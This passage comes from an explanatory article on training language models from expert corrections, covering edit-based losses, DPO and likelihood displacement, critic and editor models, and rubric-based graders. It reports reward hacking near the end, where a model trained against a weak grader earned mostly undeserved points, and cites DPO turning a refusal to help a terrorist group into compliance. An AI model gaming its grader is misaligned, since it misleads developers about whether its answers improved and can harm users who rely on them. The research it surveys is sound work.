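| Averaging | The second answer is better, by 3.7 to 3 | It learns to add the reminder, which only one expert wanted |
| Majority vote | The answers are equally good | It learns nothing about reminders |
| Adjudication | A senior expert's choice | It learns that expert's opinion |
| Written policy | Whichever answer follows the rule | It follows the rule consistently, even if the rule is a bad one |
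| Keeping each view | All three sets of scores | It depends on how the developer uses the scores |

Averaging here gives the whole decision to the one expert with a strong preference, so it is less neutral than it sounds. This may be acceptable, since the other two lose nothing by including the reminder. Averaging can also favour an answer that everybody finds tolerable over answers that one expert loves and another considers dangerous. Jafari and colleagues rightly object that nobody chose the resulting mixture of values, but a compromise isn't necessarily worse for the patient than any one expert's approach. A developer should check what the averages reward before training on them.

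**Majority vote** overrules a lone dissenter, which helps when one of three pharmacists overlooks an interaction but hurts when only one of them knows about it. It also hides how close the vote was. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two large collections of human preferences about answers to everyday requests. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In a sample of these cases, the disagreements usually came from things like length, format or an unclear request, rather than errors.

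Reward models trained on the majority's choices favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training them on every annotator's choice did not solve the problem. A language model trained with such rewards learns to answer disputed questions as if they were settled.

**Adjudication** suits disputes about facts. A senior pharmacist can look up how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin and tell the others who was right. Adjudication is less convincing when two psychiatrists disagree about how an AI should respond, because the adjudicator only adds another opinion. If several adjudicators share the work, the model may also learn opposite approaches from different cases.

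A written policy avoids this. The developer decides whether the model should mention that it is an AI, perhaps after consulting experts, and the experts then judge only whether an answer complies. VERA-MH suggests that clinicians can do this fairly reliably. But a mistake in the policy affects every answer, and experts who follow it have less opportunity to object, so it makes sense to let them flag cases where they think the policy would harm the user.

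**Keeping each expert's view** preserves the most information. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of likely scores for an answer instead of a single number. When given two pairs of answers, only one of which had strongly divided annotators, these models picked out the divisive pair 62% of the time in one dataset and 58% in the other. That is a weak signal, but standard reward models did slightly worse than chance. The new models were just as good as standard ones at predicting which answer people preferred.

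A developer could use these predictions to leave divisive pairs out of training or to send them to more experts. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their general approach before they start, and labelling their ratings with it. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who may not know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

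Some expert opinions should be discarded. If one pharmacist in three believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the model should not learn that the question is controversial. The developer has to find out why experts disagree before choosing a remedy, and the quickest way is usually to ask them.

A developer could collect three opinions on only the first 200 answers, since three raters cost three times as much as one, and calculate agreement separately for each criterion. Where agreement is high, one expert per answer is probably enough for the rest of the project, with an occasional second review. If experts often disagree on a criterion, the developer can settle the disagreement in the guidelines before paying for thousands of contradictory corrections.

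## Training the model on the corrections

Once a correction passes review, the developer has to use it to change the model. The pharmacist's edit about ibuprofen could become a text for the model to imitate, the better half of a preference pair, or training data for a separate model that learns to edit. All of these methods have some difficulty with small edits, which matters because a good answer with one dangerous sentence needs only a small edit.

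### Imitating the edited answer

In SFT, the developer shows the model the prompt and measures how much probability it gives to each token of the edited answer, given the tokens before it. For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

loss = −log p(y₁ | prompt) − log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A token that the model gives a 95% probability adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a token that it gives a 2% probability adds about 4. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. Every token has the same weight, whether it corrects a dose or a comma.

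Suppose an expert changes 10 tokens in a 200-token answer. A model that copies the original might have a loss of 0.05 on each of the 190 kept tokens and 4 on each of the 10 changed ones. The total is 49.5, or about 0.25 per token. That average would look excellent on a training chart, even though the model gives each of the expert's new tokens a probability of only about 2% and will almost always write the original token instead.

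The changed tokens still account for 40 of the 49.5 in loss, so training pushes the model towards the expert's words. But those words differ from example to example, while copying works in all of them. Training rewards copying most when the model receives the original answer and has to edit it. If the model's loss starts at 1 per token, or 200 in total, learning to copy removes three-quarters of that without teaching the model anything about drugs.

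The loss can also make a model look better at correcting than it is. During training, the model predicts each token from the expert's earlier ones. Once "avoid" is given, the rest of the warning is fairly easy to predict. In use, the model has to produce "avoid" itself, and if it writes "take" instead, the rest of the warning doesn't follow.

### SALT

An obvious remedy is to treat kept and changed tokens differently. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj did this with medical notes in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023). Two of them worked at Abridge, whose software drafted notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work. The training set contained 1,279 passages from the notes of seven doctors.

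Their method, SALT, lines up the draft with the edited text to find out what changed. In one example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The words "patient" and "aspirin" survive, "takes", "one" and "daily" disappear, and "doesn't want to take" is new. SALT then uses two losses, with adjustable weights:

loss for a kept or added token = −log p

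loss for a removed token = −log(1 − p)

If the model gives a removed word a probability of 90%, the second formula adds 2.3 to the loss. At 10% it adds only 0.1, so training makes the removed words less likely. (The formula printed in the paper applies this penalty to added words too, but the text describes the opposite aim, so this is probably a misprint.)

Yao and colleagues tested the method on T5, a family of small models. The table shows how closely the wording of the new summaries matched that of human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the corrected notes and for the data the model had originally learned to summarise from.

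| Training | Corrected notes | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on edits | – | 36.1 |
| Imitation of the edited text | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, with older examples mixed in | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| SALT on both corrected and older examples | 60.4 | 36.3 |

The gain from SALT alone was small. Mixing in one older example for every two corrected ones helped more, because a model trained only on corrections loses some of its earlier abilities. This risk applies to any training method, since a few thousand expert corrections rarely cover everything a model is supposed to handle.

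For the last row, the researchers treated older summaries that people had written from scratch as edits of the model's drafts. Before the researchers cleaned them up, these summaries differed from the drafts in about 46% of their tokens. The doctors and scribes had changed only about 6%, so ten changed tokens in 200 is a realistic number.

### Reward models and DPO

A developer can also pair the edited answer with the original and label the edit as the winner. A reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

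P(edit is better) = σ(*r*(*x*, edit) − *r*(*x*, original)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

If the edit scores 2 and the original scores 1, the probability that the expert prefers the edit is 73%. The developer trains the reward model to make this probability high for the experts' pairs, then uses its scores in reinforcement learning. In that stage the language model writes whole answers, and an answer that repeats the dangerous sentence can get a low score even if its other 190 tokens are good. This works only if the reward model has learned which of the few differences between the edit and the original matters.

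DPO avoids the reward model with a piece of algebra. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, give the main steps. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty that keeps the new model π close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model after SFT. In theory, the best model under this penalty is:

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ Z(*x*)

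Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log Z(*x*)

Z(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(edit | *x*) ÷ π_ref(edit | *x*)] − β log[π(original | *x*) ÷ π_ref(original | *x*)])

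An answer's score is β times the change in its log probability since the start of training. DPO is designed to raise the edit's score above the original's.

### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the edited answer. Suppose β is 0.1, and during training the log probability of the pharmacist's edited answer falls by 5 while that of the original falls by 15. The gap is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the edited answer than before, and the lost probability has gone to other answers, which she has never seen.

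This happens in practice, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it likelihood displacement in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They cite several papers on it, including *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024). In one case they cite, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, a small Google model that had refused a request to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency complied after DPO.

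The cited research links the problem to pairs of answers that look similar to the model, and an expert's edit closely resembles the original. The tokens before the first change are identical in both answers, so their contributions to the update cancel exactly. After the change, the same words appear in slightly different contexts, so an update that makes them less likely in the original will probably make them less likely in the edit too.

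DPO may make poor use of the information in a preference pair made from an expert's edit, which partly undermines the argument for using edits as preference data. The argument is that an edit isolates what the expert wanted to change. *DCRM* (2025), a proposed measure of the quality of preference pairs, favours pairs of this sort, on the hypothesis that the best pairs contain many desired differences and few others.

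Yao and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared SALT with DPO on the doctors' and scribes' edits. The model ranked the edited summary above the draft in 59% of test cases after SALT, and in 48% or 53% after DPO, depending on β. This is surprising, since DPO trains the model directly to rank the edit higher and SALT does not. However, the model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

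Similarity between the two answers in a pair may not be the only reason preferred answers sometimes become less likely. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. With many pairs, the updates for one pair also affected related answers in others, which could explain the drop. The experiment used clearly contrasting answers, so it doesn't rule out a separate problem with near-identical pairs.

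### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedies change the loss. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model, so it would have penalised the fall of 5 in the pharmacist's example. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, DPO-Positive works better than ordinary DPO, particularly when the two answers differ by only a few edits. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the rejected answer's dominant influence on the loss, and they limit that influence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how DPO measures the distance between the new model and the reference model.

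Another option is to leave out pairs that are too similar. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that this can work better than adding an SFT term to the loss. It seems wasteful for expert corrections, though, because the developer may have paid hundreds of dollars for each discarded pair.

Chen and colleagues propose a method called ComPO that keeps pairs of similar answers. It makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. It then uses the changes that do both to choose which direction to move the parameters. The developer can use ordinary DPO for clearly different answers and ComPO for similar ones. The researchers report better results than with existing methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

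A developer could also use SFT first and then preference training. Berger and colleagues tested this on translations that professionals had corrected, 7,000 from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian. They used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps rewarding a larger gap. The table shows scores from an automatic measure of translation quality, where higher is better.

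| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT on the corrected translations | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference pairs only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then preference pairs | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The Russian column shows the risk of using preference pairs alone. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text it was given. Preference training made the corrected translation more likely relative to the uncorrected one, but both could remain very unlikely. SFT made good translations likely, and preference training then improved them a little.

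The translators' own corrections scored 97.0 and 93.8, slightly below the best models. The measure is itself a model and may not detect the remaining errors, so these scores don't show that the models are better than the translators.

### A model that criticises and a model that edits

A developer can train separate models to correct the answering model's output, instead of training the answering model on corrections. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Nvidia did this. The data came from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Those who worked on science or programming needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer. Many of the others were generalists.

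The prompts came mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT. Open models of various sizes wrote two answers to each prompt, and three to five annotators criticised every answer in two to ten sentences. Each critique began with a rating, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings agreed most, because the outliers they inspected were usually mistaken. For drug interactions, this rule would carry the same risk as a majority vote.

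A separate group of annotators then edited the answers to follow the critiques. The researchers left out answers that most critics considered perfect or not helpful at all. The annotators produced 14,461 edited answers. Edits to code added 782 characters on average, probably comments, explanations and code for unusual cases that the original did not handle. In the other categories, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

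At first, many editors ignored the critiques and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often. This is probably because an editor who acknowledges a serious fault has to spend time fixing it, while a critic only has to point it out. The editors who ignored the critiques also shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, and deleting text is easier than writing it. A developer who pays one expert a fixed price to find and fix faults gives that expert the same incentive not to acknowledge serious ones.

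However, this project called an edit "bad" if it did not follow the critiques, and such an edit isn't always worse for the user. In one example, a critic thought an answer about weddings abroad didn't need its point about "unique experiences". The good edit removed that point. The bad edit also removed a point about the local economy, but its added point that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad seems quite useful.

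### The copying problem in practice

Wang and colleagues used SFT to train both models from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the critic to write critiques and the editor to turn a prompt, an answer and up to three critiques into the edited answer. The resulting editor returned the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the critiques named clear faults. The researchers suspect that it had learned to copy because the human editors kept most of the original tokens.

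The researchers solved this with reinforcement learning. They took 3,274 answers that had both a bad edit and a later, good one. From these they made equal numbers of preference pairs setting the good edit against the bad one and against an unchanged copy of the answer. They then trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

The editor then made four attempts at each task. The training method compares each attempt's score with the average score of the other three. If three real edits score 2 and a copy scores −1, the copy is 3 points below the average of the others, so training makes copying less likely. Each real edit is 1 point above the average of the other three attempts, so it becomes more likely. The reward model scores the answer as a whole, so a copy gains no advantage here from getting 190 tokens right. After this training, the editor no longer returned plain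 copies.

### How much the critic and editor helped

The researchers used the critic and editor to improve the answers of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an Nvidia model. The critic wrote ten critiques of each answer, a program discarded any that described the answer as perfect, and the editor revised the answer using up to three of the rest. The table compares this system with simpler versions on two benchmarks in which another model judges the answers. AlpacaEval contains easy questions, and Arena Hard contains 500 difficult ones, more than half about programming.

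| System | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained critic and editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, but the editor had only SFT | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained critic, with Nemotron as editor | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Nemotron as both critic and editor | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor without critiques, SFT only | 67.4 | 84.5 |

On easy questions, the trained critic and editor did worse than all the simpler kinds of revision, and an editor that received no critiques did best. On difficult questions, the order was roughly reversed, and revision without a trained critic lowered the score slightly. This fits the idea that human critiques matter most when the faults are hard to find. But the margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points either way, so several of these differences could be due to chance, including the 0.6-point gain from reinforcement learning, although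 that training did stop the copying.

The critic and editor also had to be large. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both without reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.3 on Arena Hard by itself, 15.8 with the smaller critic and editor, and 34.0 with the larger ones.

More computing power brought larger gains. With eight initial answers to each question, more critiques of each answer and a reward model to pick the best result, the score on Arena Hard rose to 91.0. A better selection model raised it to 92.7, above OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4 and DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. Only part of this gain came from criticism and editing. Generating 16 answers and picking the best one, with no revision, reached 88.5 with a similar amount of computing. The researchers do not report how this simpler method performs with the better selection model.

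These scores are from March 2025, and newer models are much stronger. A critic trained on the faults of 2024 models might do little to improve a current model's answers.

The researchers also had three annotators compare the full system with the unrevised model on each of 50 general questions. Of the 44 questions with valid comparisons, the full system's answer was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. Most of the improvements were slight. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

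### Putting the corrections back into the model

So far the critic and editor have improved individual answers, which takes extra computing for every question. To improve the model itself, Wang and colleagues had the full system answer about 22,600 prompts and trained models on the answers with SFT. This is distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate the output of a larger or slower system.

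| Model | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

The first two gains are so large partly because those models were learning from Nemotron, which wrote the initial answers and was already much better at this test. Nemotron's own gain of 3.4 points is a fairer estimate of what criticism, editing and selection added. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers also became more than twice as long, and automated judges often favour long answers.

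Human work probably cost far more than computing. Training the 70-billion-parameter models took 165 hours on machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 1,320 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is about $4,000, not counting the smaller models, failed experiments or the computing needed to generate answers. The 14,461 edits would have cost about $58,000 even at the $4 per paragraph that the creative writers earned, and the project also collected well over 200,000 critiques.

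### Learning from users' edits

Edits cost the developer nothing if users make them anyway. Somebody who asks a writing assistant for an email usually corrects the draft before sending it, and the product can record both versions. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) was an early proposal for using such feedback without retraining the model. The system stored users' comments on errors in a memory, and when a similar case came up, a separate model used the stored comment to repair the answer. This raised scores by up to 30 points on errors like those in the memory, but by at most 7 points when the system had to avoid similar mistakes on new examples.

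Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied how to train on logs of user edits. A developer can use SFT on the edited texts, DPO with the edited text preferred over the original, or reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing users do. The usual measure of editing is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

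The best choice depends on how thoroughly users edit. Misra and colleagues assume that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of producing the ideal answer. Under their assumptions:

distance of edited answers from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from the ideal

If γ is 0.8, editing removes at least 80% of the distance, and a model that imitates the edits should do well. SFT may teach the model to write answers that are still poor if γ is 0.1, because editing is then guaranteed to remove only 10%. For DPO, the edit only has to be better than the draft, but the data must cover the kinds of answer the model might give.

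The researchers tested this on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and another model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated users with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. Thorough users edited for all their preferences and partial users for only some of them. After training, the researchers measured how much a thorough user still had to edit, as a share of the draft's length.

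| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on summaries helped a great deal when users had edited thoroughly but hardly at all when they had not. DPO did better than SFT with partial edits, but in one case users had to edit more than before training. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to cut off the repetitions. The combined loss was by far the best for summaries but barely helped with emails when the edits were partial.

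For the last row, the researchers kept the SFT, DPO and combined models and chose between them during use. After trying each once, the system picked the model with the lowest value of:

average editing cost so far − α × √(log *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the system has used that model, and α controls how readily it tries models it has used little. This method was never the best, because it uses worse models in some rounds, but it was never far behind. It is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know how thoroughly their users edit. The pattern was similar when a different model played the user at test time.

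All the users in these tests were language models. Misra and colleagues left a study with real people to future work and did not test the reinforcement learning method. The tasks came from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

Penalising a model for the amount of editing its answers need has a more basic weakness, because a long edit isn't necessarily an important one. *PREDICT* (2024) compares three summaries of an article about hot dogs, two of them haiku written from the same instruction and the third a short sentence. By Levenshtein distance, the first haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. In a medical answer, replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes one word, while making the greeting friendlier may change ten. Training a model to minimise editing would therefore reward it more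 for fixing the greeting than for fixing the medical error.

Like complaints, users' edits miss any error that the user did not notice. If a user accepts a dangerous draft unchanged, it gets the best possible score because the user made no edits. The edits used to train SALT were more trustworthy because doctors and scribes made them, but a developer who trains on any such logs should have experts review a sample of the unchanged drafts.

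## Extending expert judgement with rubrics and automated graders

The pharmacist's edit fixes one answer, but her rubric can also be used to grade later answers. Developers therefore pay experts to write grading criteria, as in Katya's project at Mercor, and use an automated grader to apply them.

Automated graders can save a great deal of expert time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small model wrote 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. A single pass through the questions produces about 320,000 answers, which would take doctors about 80,000 hours to grade at four an hour.

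### From criteria to a reward

The expert gives each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The automated grader reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The developer then calculates:

reward = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby, and the model writes four answers, A to D. The paediatrician's rubric has four criteria, one of which deducts points for recommending ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby that young. If an answer's total score is negative, it counts as zero.

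| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends medical attention the same day | 10 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lists signs that require an ambulance | 5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −10 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0** | **0.75** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

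The average reward is 0.44, so reinforcement learning makes B much more likely and A less likely. It also makes C and D slightly more likely because their rewards are above average, even though C tells the parent to wait three days before calling a doctor and D recommends the wrong drug.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that weighted sums let an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria, so that an answer earns their points only if it meets all of them. If the paediatrician groups the first two criteria, C's reward falls to 0.25, below the new average of 0.38. D needs a larger deduction for ibuprofen.

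Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than the fixed sum but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

### Writing the criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions about law and finance. The 182 professionals who wrote them had law degrees or, for finance, a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They assigned each criterion to one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then gave it a weight between −10 and 10, within the range set for that level.

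The professionals had to write criteria that were correct, tested just one thing each and contained all the information needed to apply them. Most readers had to be able to agree on whether an answer met each criterion. Together, the criteria had to cover everything a perfect answer needs without penalising the same mistake twice. "Gives safe advice on painkillers" would break these rules because the grader would have to know which painkillers are safe. A pharmacist could instead write "Advises against ibuprofen", which a grader can apply without that knowledge.

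Criteria like this are hard to write well at the first attempt. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks with 15 to 60 criteria each, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Review seems to solve most of these problems. In PRBench, a second expert edited each rubric, an independent expert then judged the final criteria, and the experts agreed on their validity 93.9% of the time.

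Each ProfBench task took a specialist 10 to 20 hours, including writing the question and grading three answers to it. At $111 an hour, each task cost $1,110 to $2,220 before any markup, several times the cost of one correction. At the same rate, rubrics for 20,000 questions would cost roughly $33 million. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had a model write most of their rubrics from reference answers.

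### What a model gains from rubrics

The model that Gunjal and colleagues trained with rubrics outscored one trained with a grader that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Both are relative gains, so an increase from 30% to 33% would count as 10%.

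A smaller experiment compared several ways to use expert work. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader rates answers from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grader rates answers against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
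| Rubrics that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The doctors' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers, so a developer who already has reference answers may be able to turn them into rubrics cheaply.

The doctors may still be better than models at foreseeing mistakes. When the researchers removed the criteria about mistakes from a set of model-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed the same. They suspect that a model struggles to predict which mistakes will be common or serious, and that predicting them takes human expertise.

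HealthBench also favours this kind of training, because it grades answers with rubrics too. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's errors would have scored well on the test. The gain on GPQA is much smaller, but it is better evidence of real improvement because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

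A program can check the answers to some questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### How well graders agree with experts

On PRBench, automated graders agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Two experts and several models graded answers to 101 tasks. The average kappa between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts was 0.603, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse, at 0.535.

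This is only partly reassuring, since 0.589 is moderate agreement. The ProfBench experts agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.912 on 1,127 judgements, which gave the graders a higher standard to meet. Wang and colleagues scored each grader on how accurately it judged whether criteria were met, with a deduction for favouring the answers of particular models. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2 out of 100 and cost about $41 for the full test. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored 1.5 points lower and cost 50 cents. More reasoning time usually improved graders' agreement with the experts but tended to increase their bias towards particular models.

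Grading is harder when no rubric divides it into small decisions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from legal documents, spreadsheets, engineering designs and other work from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. Testing one model with nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks therefore takes roughly 2,000 hours, which costs about $220,000 at $111 an hour.

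OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't, so a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader scored 16 points above that baseline, about three-quarters of the experts' 21.

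The grader agreed less well with experts when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access or its ability to run programs in only one language. They recommend human experts as the main method and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

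### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI's 2025 project on mental health combined most of these methods. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI describes five steps:

1. **Define the problem.** Staff map the different kinds of possible harm.
2. **Measure it.** They use tests, real conversations and research with users to find out where the risks arise.
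3. **Validate the approach.** Outside experts review the definitions and policies.
4. **Reduce the risk.** OpenAI trains the model further and changes the product.
5. **Measure again.** OpenAI checks whether the changes worked and repeats the process where necessary.

The main written product is a set of guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. They describe the features of sensitive conversations and what the model should and should not do in them. For example, if a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model should respond kindly without confirming the belief. OpenAI uses the taxonomies to teach the model and to measure its behaviour.

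Some clinicians wrote ideal answers, and others analysed the model's answers, rated their safety or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the updated GPT-5 with earlier models, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

The table compares their findings with the automated scores. The third column is calculated from the second. If the share of compliant answers rises from 27% to 92%, the share of non-compliant ones falls from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction.

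| Subject | Automated score, August GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant answers | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

On every subject, the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the grader measured. They found the most improvement on suicide and self-harm, the subject that improved least by the grader's scores.

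We can't tell how much of this gap is due to the grader, because the two comparisons have different starting points. The automated scores compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model, the update had less room to improve on it. But clinicians may also care about things the taxonomies leave out, and a model trained on the taxonomies could learn to follow them very well without satisfying a psychiatrist.

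OpenAI also estimates that non-compliant answers fell by 65% to 80% in actual use. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which built the model, wrote the taxonomies and ran the tests. The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence of the three because they depend least on OpenAI's definitions. They suggest a substantial improvement, with about half of the undesired answers remaining.

### Multiplying human rewrites

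A model can also imitate experts' edits to produce more of them, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The company DeepSeek had trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason at length before answering, but its reasoning could be hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then gave a language model the originals and rewrites as examples and had it rewrite more reasoning in the same way, and people checked all of its rewrites.

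DeepSeek started from thousands of questions, kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, and used the resulting texts to train R1 before reinforcement learning. It does not report how many texts people rewrote by hand, so we can't calculate how many the model produced for each of those.

Given a few examples, a model can probably turn most stilted reasoning into natural prose. This approach is less suitable for specialist knowledge, because a model that hasn't learned about a drug interaction could imitate a pharmacist's style and still get the interaction wrong.

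### How models exploit the grader

Training a model on a score can raise the score without making the answers better, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers with the same rubrics as a check.

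The researchers examined the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and counted a point as undeserved if all three checking models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of undeserved points rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent progress came from the grader's mistakes. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

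Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training, showed the same problem. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 undeserved points into three groups. These examples use the warfarin question:

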